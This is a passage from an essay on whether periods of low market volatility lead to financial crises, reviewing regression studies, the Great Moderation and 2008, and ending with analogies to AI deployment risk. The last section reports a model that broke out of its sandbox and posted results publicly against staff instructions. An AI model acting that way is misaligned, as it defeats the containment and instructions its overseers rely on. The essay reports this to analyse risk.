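The first sum grows when the trend is far from actual volatility, and the second grows when the trend bends. The constant λ, which they set at 5,000, controls how smooth the trend is. They recalculated the trend for each year using only data up to and including that year, since an investor in 1925 couldn't have known how volatile the 1930s would be.

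Suppose the trend in volatility is 15%. A year with volatility of 12% counts as −3 for "low volatility" and 0 for "high volatility", while a year at 20% counts as 0 for low and 5 for high. Danielsson and colleagues averaged each measure over the previous five years and used both to predict whether a crisis would start. Separating them matters because the danger might rise both when volatility is below trend and when it is above, and the two effects would then cancel out in a single measure.

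The prediction came from a logit regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. If *p* is the chance that a crisis starts in a given year, the regression models log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) as a weighted sum of the predictors, using the weights that best fit the data. The other predictors were income per person, inflation, the change in public debt, a measure of political competition, recent crises, and the region and decade.

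### What the regression found

Without these other predictors, a higher level of volatility did go with more crises. The relation disappeared once they were included, mainly because volatile countries also tended to have high inflation and changing public debts. Low volatility kept its predictive power, with a weight of −0.31. (The minus sign means more crises, because low volatility is a negative number.)

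The paper reports that a 1% decrease in volatility below its trend leads to a 1.01% increase in the probability of a crisis. Both figures are percentage points, not relative changes. The regression's weights imply an average crisis rate of about 3.4% a year, so if volatility averages one point further below its trend for five years, the chance of a crisis rises to about 4.4%, an increase of almost a third.

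Danielsson and colleagues don't state whether a percentage point in their regression refers to monthly or annual volatility. If it is annual, a fall from 20% to 19% is enough to produce the effect. If it is monthly, annual volatility has to fall from 20% to about 16.5%, because annual volatility is √12 (about 3.5) times monthly volatility. The estimated effect of a given fall in volatility is therefore over three times as large if the point is annual.

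The effect was largest, at 1.01 points, when volatility was averaged over five years. It was 0.64 points with one year of data, 0.68 with two and 0.84 with ten, and was no longer statistically clear with 11. These figures are not directly comparable, because a single year at one point below the trend lowers the five-year average by only 0.2 points. But the pattern fits the idea that people take a few years to get used to a calm, and after a decade or so see it as normal.

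If the calm caused the increase in crises, the offset would be more than 100%, because crises became more likely. This is the strongest of the three claims in the first section, but it applies to a country that is calmer than it used to be, not to one that has always been calm. A permanently calm country has a low trend, so its volatility doesn't count as low. For such countries, the study offers only a rough comparison. Developed countries had lower volatility than emerging ones but more crises, at 3.5% of years against 2.5%. They also differed in many other ways, such as how much of the economy depended on banks.

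The contrast between low and high volatility is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. High volatility had a weight of 0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the size of the low-volatility effect. After the Second World War, both high and low volatility predicted crises. In a draft of the same paper, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2016) reported that unusually high and low volatility were both significant predictors. In the published version, they call the evidence for high volatility weak. It may be safest to conclude only that calm is not a sign of safety, and to leave open whether it is more dangerous than turbulence.

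### How often would the alarm be right?

Researchers often score a warning signal by its area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the signal is stronger in a randomly chosen year when a crisis started than in a randomly chosen year when none did. A coin toss scores 50% and a perfect signal scores 100%. Low volatility scored 76% (95% confidence interval: 72% to 80%), and Danielsson and colleagues called it "a reliable signal" for policymakers.

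Because crises are rare, an alarm with a good score can still give many false alarms. If a country has a crisis once every 37 years on average, 3,700 country-years will include about 100 crises. An alarm with a score of about 76% could catch 70% of those crises while also going off in 30% of the other years. That would mean 70 crises caught and 1,080 false alarms, so only about 6 alarms in 100 would come just before a crisis.

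| | Crisis | No crisis | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 70 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| No alarm | 30 | 2,520 | 1.2% |
| All years | 100 | 3,600 | 2.7% |

A crisis is five times as likely with the alarm as without it, but usually no crisis follows the alarm.

Making the alarm stricter helps only modestly. If the signal follows a bell curve in both kinds of year, a threshold that only 10% of ordinary years cross would catch only about 39% of crises, and about 10 alarms in 100 would be right. Allowing three years for a crisis to occur helps more. The chance of at least one crisis in that time is about 8%, so if the alarm went off in 70% of three-year periods with a crisis and 30% of those without one, about 17 alarms in 100 would be right.

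The score of 76% may also overstate how well low volatility predicts crises. To calculate it, Danielsson and colleagues removed the other predictors from the regression, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they also removed the region and decade. If they didn't, part of the score comes from knowing that the 1930s had many crises and the 1950s had few, which nobody knew in advance. The effect could be large, because the usual measure of fit for a logit regression was 0.106 with all the predictors included and fell to 0.029 without region and decade.

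A better test is to predict crises using only data that existed at the time. Danielsson and colleagues estimated the relation between volatility and crises on data up to 1980, used it to predict crises in 1981, then added a year of data and repeated the process up to 2010. The predictions were more accurate than a constant guess, including when the researchers started in 1960 instead.

### Where the relation is weak

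The study reports 259 banking crises, but its evidence comes from fewer than half of them. An average crisis rate of 2.9% over 3,700 country-years implies about 107 crises, and the paper lists about 110. The rest presumably happened in years without share price data. The main regression also requires data on inflation, debt and politics, which leaves 2,134 country-years and probably about 70 crises.

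Many of those crises are not independent, since 15 countries had one between 2007 and 2009. Danielsson and colleagues therefore grouped the crises into 48 episodes and averaged the volatility of the preceding five years within each. On average, volatility was 0.53 points below its trend, with a *p*-value of 0.048. If there were no real relation, a gap this large would arise by chance just under 5% of the time.

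That result is fragile. Volatility was below its trend before 27 of the 48 episodes and above it before the other 21. A fair coin would land heads at least 27 times in 48 tosses about a quarter of the time. The negative average comes from six episodes: three in Argentina and one each in Indonesia, Mexico and Peru. Without them, the average is +0.18, slightly above trend. Argentina and Peru had hyperinflation around 1990, which probably raised their trends so much that fairly turbulent years afterwards counted as calm.

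The main regression depends less on those countries. Low volatility also predicted crises among developed countries alone, with an effect of 1.40 points. It did so from 1985 to 2006, before the 2008 crisis, and in a sample that excluded the Great Depression, the world wars and four later waves of crises.

Low volatility did not predict crises before 1914. The estimate for that period has the opposite sign, but with only 239 observations it is too imprecise to mean much. Danielsson and colleagues point out that few people owned shares in the nineteenth century and that most banks were partnerships, whose owners had different reasons to take risks. This is a plausible explanation for the difference. Still, although the data cover 211 years, they support the finding only for about the last hundred.

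Danielsson and colleagues also found no relation between low volatility and crises in a smaller sample, which used the economists Christina Romer and David Romer's list of financial crises in 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006. Reinhart and Rogoff's dates for the same countries and years gave the same result, so the choice of crisis dates didn't explain it. When Danielsson and colleagues extended the period for those countries to 1800–2010, low volatility did predict crises. They conclude that a test needs a long sample, because more than half of the countries had no crisis in the shorter one. Still, investors or regulators who had only those four decades of data from 24 rich countries couldn't have learned about the effect.

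The size of the effect also depends on the method used to estimate the trend. Danielsson and colleagues chose one that James Hamilton, an economist who specializes in time series, has argued nobody should use. They also tried his alternative, along with a simple ten-year average and a different value of λ, and low volatility remained statistically significant each time. Its weight barely changed with the ten-year average, from −0.31 to −0.30, but shrank to −0.03 with Hamilton's method. If both weights are in the same units, the effect under Hamilton's method is about a tenth of the original.

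### Do people borrow more after a calm?

In Minsky's account, calm leads to crisis through more lending and smaller buffers against losses. Danielsson and colleagues looked for these changes in credit data for 37 countries since the 1960s, and in data on the leverage of banks and other financial firms in 31 countries since the 1980s. After several years of low volatility, both credit and leverage tended to be further above their trends. The result for leverage held even when they allowed for the amount of credit in the economy.

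This is evidence for the partial offset, but the offset's size is hard to establish. In the text, one point of low volatility goes with increases of 0.73% in credit and 0.63% in leverage, while the results table gives weights of 2.64 and 0.59. The leverage regression also has only 118 observations.

It makes an even larger difference whether the study measures volatility in annual or monthly points, which is unclear. Suppose financial firms have leverage of 12 when annual volatility is 20%, and their leverage rises by 0.59 after volatility falls by one point. If the point is annual, volatility falls to 19%, and the extra leverage cancels over 90% of the gain in safety. If the point is monthly, annual volatility falls to about 16.5%, and the extra leverage cancels only about a quarter of the gain. (Both calculations use the volatility of shares in place of the volatility of the firms' assets.)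 The study is therefore compatible with extra leverage cancelling anything from a small part of the gain to nearly all of it.

Low volatility still predicts crises after accounting for how much people have borrowed, which suggests that encouraging borrowing is not the only way calm leads to crises. When Danielsson and colleagues added a measure of excess credit, the coefficient on low volatility strengthened from −0.31 to −0.51, although the second estimate comes from a smaller sample that starts in the 1960s.

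There are at least two explanations. Calm may lead banks to make riskier loans as well as more of them. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' model, for example, banks switched to riskier projects after one good period. Or something else may produce both the calm and the later crisis. Financial deregulation, for example, could make markets run smoothly for some years while allowing banks to make worse loans. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. It controls for inflation and debt, but no regression can control for every possible common cause, so the paper's statement that low volatility "leads to" credit build-ups is stronger than its evidence.

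### Credit growth as a rival predictor

Credit growth was a known warning sign before anyone tested low volatility in this way. In the best-known study, published in 2012, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor used data on bank loans in 14 developed countries from 1870 onwards and found that crises were more likely after rapid credit growth, with an AUC of 72%. Using the same sample and crisis dates, Danielsson and colleagues report an AUC of 80% for low volatility alone and 85% for low volatility and credit growth together. They warn that the eight-point gap between the studies may not be meaningful, because the studies used different models. The gain from combining low volatility with credit growth is more informative, because it suggests that each provides information about crisis risk that the other doesn't.

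*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) repeated the credit test on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and confirmed that credit growth predicts crises, but only modestly. When the ratio of private debt to national output grew by one standard deviation more over three years, the chance of a crisis in the next three years was 5.3 percentage points higher. For household debt alone, it was 9.2 points higher.

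Their predictions improved greatly when they looked for fast growth in both debt and asset prices. They sorted country-years by the growth in business debt and share prices over the previous three years, then counted how many were followed by a crisis within the next three.

| Growth in share prices | Lowest fifth of debt growth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 4% | 4% | 19% |
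| Middle third | 4% | 8% | 19% |
| Highest third | 12% | 11% | 45% |

When share prices rose without much business borrowing, a crisis followed about one time in nine. Crises were more common after heavy borrowing without a share boom, and much more common when the two occurred together. The pattern was similar for households, with a crisis following 37% of the country-years in which household debt and house prices had both grown fast. In the 19 country-years when business borrowing, share prices, household debt and house prices had all grown fast, a crisis followed 79% of the time.

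Much of these figures' advantage over 6 correct alarms in 100 comes from how each calculation defines success. Greenwood and colleagues count an alarm as right if a crisis follows within three years. Within one year, the figure for business debt and share prices drops from 45% to 13%. Their alarm also misses 60% of crises because it is strict, with only about 6% of country-years setting it off. If either the business or the household alarm counts, the two together catch 64% of crises, and 36% of the alarms are right. When Greenwood and colleagues varied the thresholds, the AUC was between 74% and 77%, about the same as for low volatility.

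The 75 country-years with a business alarm also come in runs. The 34 that were followed by a crisis preceded only 20 different crises, so the 45% figure is less certain than it would be with 75 separate cases. The results hold when the analysis ends before the 2008 crisis, so they aren't just a product of that crisis.

Greenwood and colleagues regard their evidence as support for Minsky, and it does support the later part of his story, in which heavy borrowing and high prices end in a crisis. But they didn't measure whether the booms began in calm markets. Share prices can rise quickly while swinging widely, and credit can grow for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of risk. Baron and Xiong's evidence on bank shares has the same limit.

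Two more recent pieces of research on credit look at the lenders and the loans, but neither tests whether calm markets preceded crises or bad loans. UNSW BusinessThink's *Foreign banks and credit booms* describes research on how the mix of lenders in a boom can signal a higher risk of crisis. The worrying lenders are foreign banks and banks with a small market share. *Credit Deepening and Bank Asset Quality* (2026) uses data from 58 countries between 2010 and 2024 to look for early signs of bad loans, which are easier to study than crises because they are much more common.

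### A separate test of low volatility

*Predicting Financial Crises*, by the International Monetary Fund's Hennig, Iossifov and Varghese (2023), compares two signals based on low volatility with three measures of credit growth. It uses quarterly data for 108 countries from 1995 to 2017 and a different list of crises. One signal is based only on low volatility in shares, government bonds and currencies. The other combines low volatility with fast growth in share and house prices and cheap government borrowing.

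| Quarters before the crisis | Low volatility | Best of three credit measures | Low volatility and rising prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.8% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| 6 | 80.1% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 65.4% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 68.8% | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| 12 | 70.2% | 65.7% | 75.0% |

The figures are AUCs. Low volatility beats every credit measure at three of the five horizons, and the combined signal beats all of them at all five. The result is useful support for Danielsson and colleagues because the test uses different crisis dates, more countries and markets besides shares.

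However, the score for low volatility falls from 80% to under 64% when the horizon changes from six quarters to eight. Such a drop has no obvious economic explanation, so it probably reflects the small number of crises. The sample has 53, and 25 of them began between 2007 and 2009. A signal that happened to be strong in many countries six quarters before the global crisis would get a high score at that horizon, even if it failed for other crises.

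Hennig and colleagues also calculated how often the combined signal was right. When it was in the top fifth of a country's own range, a crisis followed within three years 22.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for all quarters. When the threshold was loosened to the top third, the figure was 16.7%. About four in five of the stricter alarms were therefore false, even though the signal included rising asset prices and a crisis at any point in the next three years counted as a success.

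### Calm and economic growth

A calm period that leads to a crisis may also have helped people beforehand, by encouraging investment that would not otherwise have happened. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer measured both effects in *The impact of risk cycles on business cycles* (2022, published in a journal in 2023). The study covers 73 countries since 1900 and looks at growth in national output instead of crises.

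It also measures calm differently, by how long the calm has lasted. The measure drops to zero in any year when volatility is above its trend. In a year when volatility is below its trend, the measure becomes 0.08 plus 0.92 times the previous year's value, so after *n* calm years in a row it equals 1 − 0.92ⁿ.

| Calm years in a row | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of low risk | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

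Each further calm year adds less to the measure than the one before, as it would for someone gradually becoming convinced that risk is low. One slightly turbulent year resets the measure to zero, even after twenty calm ones, which is a much bigger drop than Bayes' rule would usually produce. Danielsson and colleagues use the measure as a stand-in for people's beliefs about risk, which they couldn't observe directly. In their simulations, it had a correlation of 0.81 with the beliefs of people who used Bayes' rule.

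They then averaged the measure across countries, giving more weight to larger economies. When this global figure was one standard deviation higher, a typical country's output grew by an extra 1.5% over the first two years and then lost 0.8%, for a net gain of about 0.7%. A similar increase in the duration of *high* risk reduced output by 1.5%, without an initial boom.

So on average, calm was good for growth even after the bust. But in the tenth of countries where credit was already growing fastest that year, the bust was three times as large and lasted longer, and the net effect of the same increase in global calm was a loss of 0.65%. Danielsson and colleagues also found that the benefit of additional calm shrank as the calm went on. Once global calm had lasted longer than in about 85% of the years in the sample, further calm reduced growth over the following two years.

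This is the clearest historical evidence that what follows a quiet period depends on what people do during it. The same quiet markets were associated with a net gain in growth in most countries and a net loss in those borrowing fastest. But lower growth is not a crisis, and a loss of 0.65% is smaller than that of an ordinary recession. A country could also gain on average while becoming more exposed to a rare disaster.

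The study also includes some direct evidence of risk-taking. When global risk had been low for longer, the share of bonds issued by less creditworthy borrowers first rose by 2.7% and later fell by 1.1%. Investment and flows of foreign money into shares and bonds also rose and then fell. Calm in a country's own stock market had almost no effect on any of these. *How global risk perceptions affect economic growth* (Daníelsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2022) concludes that national authorities have limited power over such cycles. The finding on local calm also complicates the 2018 result, which was based on each country's own volatility. Some of the apparent response to local calm may have been a response to calm elsewhere.

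Danielsson and colleagues tried harder here to test whether calm itself affects growth. Good economic news can both calm markets and raise growth, so the two can occur together without one causing the other. They therefore used American natural disasters and unexpected changes in share trading volume to predict global calm, and tested whether the predicted part still affected growth in other countries. It did, with the same boom and bust. But the prediction also used the volatility of American shares, which itself responds to economic news. They acknowledge the problem and write that they "still do not make strong identification claims".

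## Did the Great Moderation help to cause the crisis of 2008?

Cross-country averages can't show what caused any one crisis. Most people who call calm dangerous are thinking of the 2008 crisis. It followed the Great Moderation, more than two decades in which growth and inflation in rich countries were unusually steady.

### How calm was it?

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, measured the swings in annual growth of American output and found a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points in the 1960s, 2.7 in the 1970s, 2.6 in the 1980s and 1.5 from 1990 to 2001. The drop within the 1980s seems to have been abrupt. McConnell and Perez Quiros (1998), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, dated it to the first quarter of 1984 and found that the variance of quarterly growth had been more than four times as large before then. Variance is the square of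 the standard deviation, so typical swings had roughly halved. Inflation steadied even more, according to research that Bernanke (2004) cited in *The Great Moderation*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, which found that its variability had fallen by about two thirds.

Recessions also became rarer. The expansions before the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 lasted 92 and 120 months, compared with a postwar average of 58, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). Each recession lasted eight months.

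Financial markets were much less calm than the economy. Stock and Watson found that long-term interest rates remained as volatile as in the 1970s. American share prices fell by more than a fifth on one day in October 1987, and the VIX averaged over 20 in every year from 1997 to 2003. It then dropped to an average of about 13 in 2005 and 2006. By the time of the crisis, the economy had been calm for over twenty years, but markets for only about three. Calm markets could encourage risk-taking by loosening risk limits, which respond to market prices, while a calm economy could do so more by making recessions seem less likely.

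Some people thought the business cycle was nearly over. McConnell and Perez Quiros quoted a 1996 *Wall Street Journal* article that called it "tamed", but they thought this was premature. In his January 2003 address to the American Economic Association, *Macroeconomic Priorities*, the Nobel laureate Robert Lucas said that the problem of preventing depressions "has been solved, for all practical purposes". He also estimated how much consumption people would give up to get rid of the remaining fluctuations. His formula was ½γσ², where σ is the standard deviation of consumption around its trend and γ measures how much people dislike risk. With σ at 3.2% and γ at 1, they would give up about 0.05% of consumption. Even with γ at 4, the top of the range he considered plausible, they would give up only 0.2%.

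Lucas estimated σ from the years 1947 to 2001, which included no depression, and assumed that deviations from the trend follow a bell curve. His calculation therefore measures the harm from ordinary ups and downs, and is little use for estimating the harm from a rare collapse. When a journalist at Time later asked whether he had changed his mind, he replied, "Why don't we wait until the recession/depression actually arrives?" American unemployment peaked at 10% in 2009, compared with about 25% in 1933, so his claim about depressions arguably still held. But the economy was capable of a much worse recession than those of 1990 and 2001.

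### Policy, structure or luck?

Bernanke grouped the explanations for the calm into better monetary policy, changes in the structure of the economy, and good luck.

The argument for crediting policy is that central banks learned to respond more strongly to inflation. Suppose inflation rises by two percentage points. If the central bank raises its interest rate by only one point, the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing falls, which encourages spending and pushes inflation up further. If it raises the rate by three points, that cost rises and inflation slows. Several studies that Bernanke cited found that the Federal Reserve's response was too weak before 1979 and strong enough afterwards.

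The best-known structural explanation is that firms got better at managing their stocks of unsold goods. When sales dip, a carmaker with a small stock doesn't have to cut production as sharply as one with a large stock. McConnell and Perez Quiros traced the change in 1984 to durable goods such as cars, and found that inventories shrank as a share of durable-goods output at about the same time.

Stock and Watson attributed most of the fall in volatility to luck. They attributed 10–25% of it to better policy, 20–30% to smaller shocks to productivity and commodity prices, and 40–60% to "other, unknown forms of good luck". The last category is a label for what they couldn't explain, since they observed only that forecasting errors had become smaller.

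Bernanke replied that good policy can look like luck. If people trust the central bank to control inflation, a jump in the oil price has less effect on wages and other prices. An economist who infers the size of shocks from their effects will then conclude that the shocks have become smaller.

Low measured risk was misleading if the calm was luck, but if the calm came from policy or changes in the economy's structure, the economy really was safer and any danger came from how people responded. Bernanke warned that if luck was the explanation, volatility might return to the levels of the 1970s. But he didn't discuss whether calm would lead people to take more risk. He even listed as a benefit that steady inflation "reduces the resources devoted to hedging inflation risks". Hedging less is sensible when risk has fallen, but it also increases exposure.

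### What built up during the calm

American household debt rose from roughly half of national output in the mid-1980s to about 70% in 2000 and nearly 100% in 2007. More than half of the increase came in the last seven years, when the economy had already been calm for a long time.

Banks and investment firms also relied heavily on very short-term loans. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis reported that at the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had capital of $11.8 billion and liabilities of $383.6 billion, a leverage ratio of about 34. It was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, about six times its capital, and had to renew those loans every day. In Minsky's terms, this was an extreme form of speculative finance. Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, when lenders stopped renewing its loans.

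Measured risk was low, but Adrian and Shin's figures give little sign that falling VaR estimates caused the big investment banks to raise their leverage before 2007. If calm contributed to the crisis, it probably did so mostly in other ways, such as by raising asset prices or making lenders less careful about loan quality.

There is some evidence that economic calm raises asset prices. In *The Declining Equity Premium*, Lettau, Ludvigson and Wachter (2004) estimated when the American economy moved into a state of low volatility. These shifts explained 30–60% of the postwar variation in the logarithm of the ratio of share prices to dividends, depending on how consumption was measured. In their model, investors who face less economic risk accept lower returns and so pay more for shares.

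Suppose a share pays a dividend of 3 a year, growing by 3% annually. Investors who want a 7% return will pay 3/(0.07 − 0.03), or 75. If a steadier economy makes them content with 6%, they will pay 100. If they later want 7% again, the price falls by a quarter, even though the dividend is growing as expected. An investor who borrowed 80 to buy the share at 100 would then owe more than it was worth. A calm economy can therefore make an asset's price more sensitive to changes in the return investors want, even if everyone prices it correctly.

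Lettau and colleagues' model accounts for a significant part of the rise in share prices in the late 1990s. In the version published in 2008, they report a strong correlation between slow movements in economic volatility and in the stock market. But postwar America had only a few such movements, so the correlation is based on few independent observations. American share prices also roughly halved between 2000 and 2002 without causing a banking crisis, probably because people had bought most of those shares with their own money, while they bought houses mostly with borrowed money. The research supports a link from calm to high prices, but whether high prices lead to a crisis depends on debt.

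### Debt can make booms smoother

Calm may have led people to borrow, but borrowing can also affect how calm the economy looks. Petrella, Jensen and colleagues (2017) argue in *Leverage and Deepening Business Cycle Skewness* that rising leverage made American booms smoother and recessions worse.

Suppose a firm owns land worth 100 and wants to borrow 92 against it. Its lender will lend only a fixed share of the land's value.

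| Lender's limit | Debt at first | If land rises by 10% | If land falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 66 | 54 |
| 90% | 90 | 92 | 81 |

With the tight limit, the firm always borrows as much as it can, so its debt rises by 6 in good times and falls by 6 in bad times. With the looser limit, it borrows only 2 more in good times, because it has all the credit it wants, but it has to repay 9 in bad times. If good and bad times are equally likely, the standard deviation of the change in debt falls from 6 to 5.5, even though the repayment in bad times is 50% larger. Someone who looked only at the standard deviation would think the firm had become slightly safer.

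American data show a similar pattern. Petrella and colleagues compared the years before mid-1984 with the years from then to 2016. The standard deviation of annual growth fell from 3.07% to 1.75%. Swings below the average were about 6% larger than swings above it in the first period and 36% larger in the second. Skewness, which is negative when the extreme values are mostly low, went from −0.10 to −1.30. Skewness is very sensitive to a single deep recession, and the second period includes the one after 2008.

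In an earlier draft, Jensen, Petrella and colleagues (2017) divided the speed at which output fell in each recession by the normal variability of growth at the time. This ratio averaged 1.22% in the seven recessions before 1984 and 2.90% in the three afterwards. Part of the increase arose because growth normally varied less after 1984, which made the divisor smaller. Without that adjustment, the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 looked much like earlier ones.

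The economists then built a model of households and firms that borrow against property, and gradually raised the share of the property's value they could borrow. This change alone reproduced up to half of the asymmetry in growth after 1984. Almost all of the effect came from firms, because households in the model always wanted more credit than they could get.

They also simulated a boom of the same size, followed by identical bad shocks, in several versions of the model. Output fell further in the versions with higher borrowing limits. When easier credit caused the boom, debt grew more than twice as much as in an equally large boom with other causes, and the recession afterwards was much deeper.

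But higher leverage didn't explain the Great Moderation itself. When Petrella and colleagues raised the borrowing limits in line with American data, overall volatility barely fell. To get a drop of about 40%, they also had to make the shocks smaller. Even then, recessions remained much sharper than booms, so smaller shocks didn't protect the economy from the effects of debt.

The model assumes the rise in leverage, which the economists attribute to financial deregulation from the early 1980s onwards. If they are right, deregulation could have produced the debt even if nobody had responded to the calm. Their work supports the idea that a steady boom can hide a growing danger, but not that the steadiness caused the borrowing.

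### Other causes of the crisis

The most direct rival explanation is careless mortgage lending. Subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit records, grew from less than a tenth of new American mortgages in 2003 to about a fifth in 2005 and 2006. Many of the firms that made these loans quickly sold them, so they had little reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Defaults rose in 2006 and 2007, while unemployment was still 5% or less, so many of the loans were bad even in a healthy economy. Weak regulation allowed this lending to spread. Unlike a general explanation based on economic calm, this one explains why the losses began with American mortgages.

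Foreign savings help explain why so much money was available. In 2005 Bernanke argued that China, oil exporters and other countries were saving more than they invested at home, and that much of the surplus was flowing to the United States. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 1% to 5.25% between June 2004 and June 2006, but long-term rates rose little. Spain and Ireland also borrowed heavily from abroad and had large housing booms.

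Others blame the Federal Reserve for keeping its rate at 1% from June 2003 to June 2004. The economist John Taylor argued that the rate should have been much higher, given the state of the economy. Low rates fit the timing of the borrowing better than calm does, because the economy had been calm since 1984 but household debt grew fastest after 2000. But the two explanations overlap, because the Federal Reserve could keep rates low only while inflation was under control.

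Expected rescues explain why lenders charged highly leveraged institutions so little. A lender who expects the government to rescue a bank doesn't need to believe that the bank is safe. Because lenders expected a rescue, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed mortgages, could borrow almost as cheaply as the government, and the government did take them over in September 2008. But Baron and Xiong found that bank shareholders also underestimated the danger in credit booms. Expected rescues don't explain that, because shareholders usually lose heavily in a rescue.

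None of these accounts easily explains why the panic was so sudden. Losses on mortgages had been growing for at least a year when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, yet the VIX then more than quadrupled. *Self-Fulfilling Risk Panics* (Bacchetta, Tille and van Wincoop, 2010) proposes that fear of volatile prices can make prices volatile, as in Khorrami and Mendo's model of shared expectations.

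In the simplest version of their argument, an asset's price today is *Q* = *a* − *bR*, where *a* and *b* are constants and *R* is the variance of tomorrow's price. Tomorrow's price depends in the same way on tomorrow's risk, so today's risk is *b*² times the variance of tomorrow's risk. This condition holds if risk is zero, but it can also hold if risk fluctuates simply because people expect it to. The economy can switch from one situation to the other without any news about what the asset will pay.

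Bacchetta and colleagues' model also explains the timing of the panic, or at least its severity. People's fears need a shared focus, and the thin capital of financial institutions could provide one. Prices fall further when capital is lower. The model takes the earlier losses as given, so one of the other explanations has to account for them. Calm could also play a role, because self-fulfilling changes in risk move prices more when investors are less averse to risk, but the economists didn't examine whether calm makes investors less averse.

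### Calm periods without a comparable crisis

If calm were enough to cause a crisis, we would expect other calm periods to have ended as badly. Several did not.

There were hardly any banking crises anywhere in the world under the Bretton Woods system, which kept exchange rates fixed from the end of the Second World War until 1971. American growth was still more volatile in the 1960s than in the 1990s, during the Great Moderation, but Bernanke noted that its volatility fell significantly between 1955 and 1970. Governments at the time limited the interest rates banks could pay, much of banks' lending, and flows of money between countries. This suggests that strict limits on exposure can keep a calm period safe for decades. A supporter of Minsky could reply that people still remembered the Depression, and that the first signs of financial trouble appeared in 1966.

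Australia's experience is harder to reconcile with the view that calm helped cause the crisis. It had no recession between 1991 and 2020, and its households owed more relative to their incomes than American households did. None of its large banks failed in 2008, although the government had to guarantee their borrowing. Australian banks had made far fewer subprime loans than American banks. The comparison suggests that calm and household debt together don't always lead to a banking crisis, and that the quality of the loans matters a great deal.

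Markets were even quieter in 2017 than before the crisis, with the VIX averaging about 11. Some investors bought products that paid off as long as volatility stayed low. On February 5, 2018, the VIX more than doubled in a day, and one of the largest of these products lost over 90% of its value. American share prices fell by about 4% that day, but no bank failed. The calm had clearly encouraged some investors to make a dangerous bet, but the bet was too small relative to the financial system to do much harm to anyone else.

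Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation* leaves open whether the crisis interrupted the calm or ended it. Gadea-Rivas, Gomez-Loscos and Perez-Quiros (2014), in *Great Moderation and Great Recession*, found that American output volatility had stayed low despite the crisis, and the version published in 2018 confirmed this. *Does the Great Recession imply the end of the Great Moderation?* tested several advanced countries and reached the same conclusion. The crisis had a severe but brief effect on growth and no lasting effect on its volatility.

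This makes it less likely that the Great Moderation was only luck. People before 2008 seem to have been right that ordinary fluctuations had become smaller, but they were wrong to treat this as evidence about rare disasters. An article on the economics site VoxEU suggests that the calm had more to do with the shape of expansions than with milder recessions, and that weak expansions may be its downside. If so, the fall in volatility was not good evidence that recessions had become less dangerous.

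The American expansion that began in 2009 lasted 128 months, longer than any before it, and ended because of a pandemic. Household debt fell from nearly 100% of national output to about 75% over that decade, and new rules made banks hold more capital. We can't tell from this whether calm no longer encouraged people to take risks, or whether it still did but the rules and the memory of 2008 held them back.

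The Great Moderation therefore probably contributed to the crisis by making high asset prices and thin safety margins look reasonable, but it wasn't enough on its own. Nobody has measured how much it contributed. To do so, researchers would need to compare lenders who faced the same interest rates, rules and chances of rescue but had experienced different levels of economic stability.

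## What in AI would correspond to volatility, leverage and forced sales?

A calm market becomes dangerous in steps, from low measured risk to higher leverage and then to forced sales. Each step has a rough counterpart in AI. The examples below concern a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by itself.

| Finance | AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured volatility | Rate of minor failures in use and in tests | The agent deletes a wrong file in one task out of 1,000 |
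| Leverage | Permissions, autonomy and critical tasks, relative to the checks and human fallback that remain | The agent can change a live payment system, and nobody reviews its changes |
| Illiquidity | Difficulty of withdrawing a system that others depend on | The engineers who used to do the work have left |
| Forced sale | Emergency withdrawal | The firm switches off the agent after a serious failure, and payments stop |
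| Correlated losses | Many users relying on one model | A thousand firms' agents share the same flaw |

If a firm's agent does a million tasks a year and has a minor failure in one of every 1,000, the firm has 1,000 failures to study and will soon notice if the rate halves. But it may have no severe failures to learn from.

Commercial pressure may improve AI's record on minor failures faster than it reduces the danger of severe ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that pay more for safer AI because failures cost them money, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. The model leaves out catastrophic risks. A firm that would bear only a small part of a catastrophe's losses has much less reason to pay to prevent it.

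Leverage is harder to translate, because AI has no single ratio like assets to capital. Suppose an insurer's AI system handles 1,000 claims a day and its staff could handle 200 without it, a ratio of 5. If the system's workload doubles and the insurer halves its staff, the ratio rises to 20, and a one-day outage leaves 1,900 unprocessed claims instead of 800. But the ratio doesn't reflect what the system is permitted to do. A system that drafts letters and one that makes payments could have the same ratio and expose the insurer to very different losses.

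An incident at the AI developer OpenAI illustrates illiquidity. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that some staff had limited access to a new model that could work for long periods without help. When they tested it on a public programming contest, they told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and posted the results on GitHub. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model.

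The pause was fairly easy because only a few people, all inside the company, were using the model. It would have been much harder if hospitals had relied on it. OpenAI still couldn't undo everything. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it. This did no harm, though it would have if the post had leaked a password.

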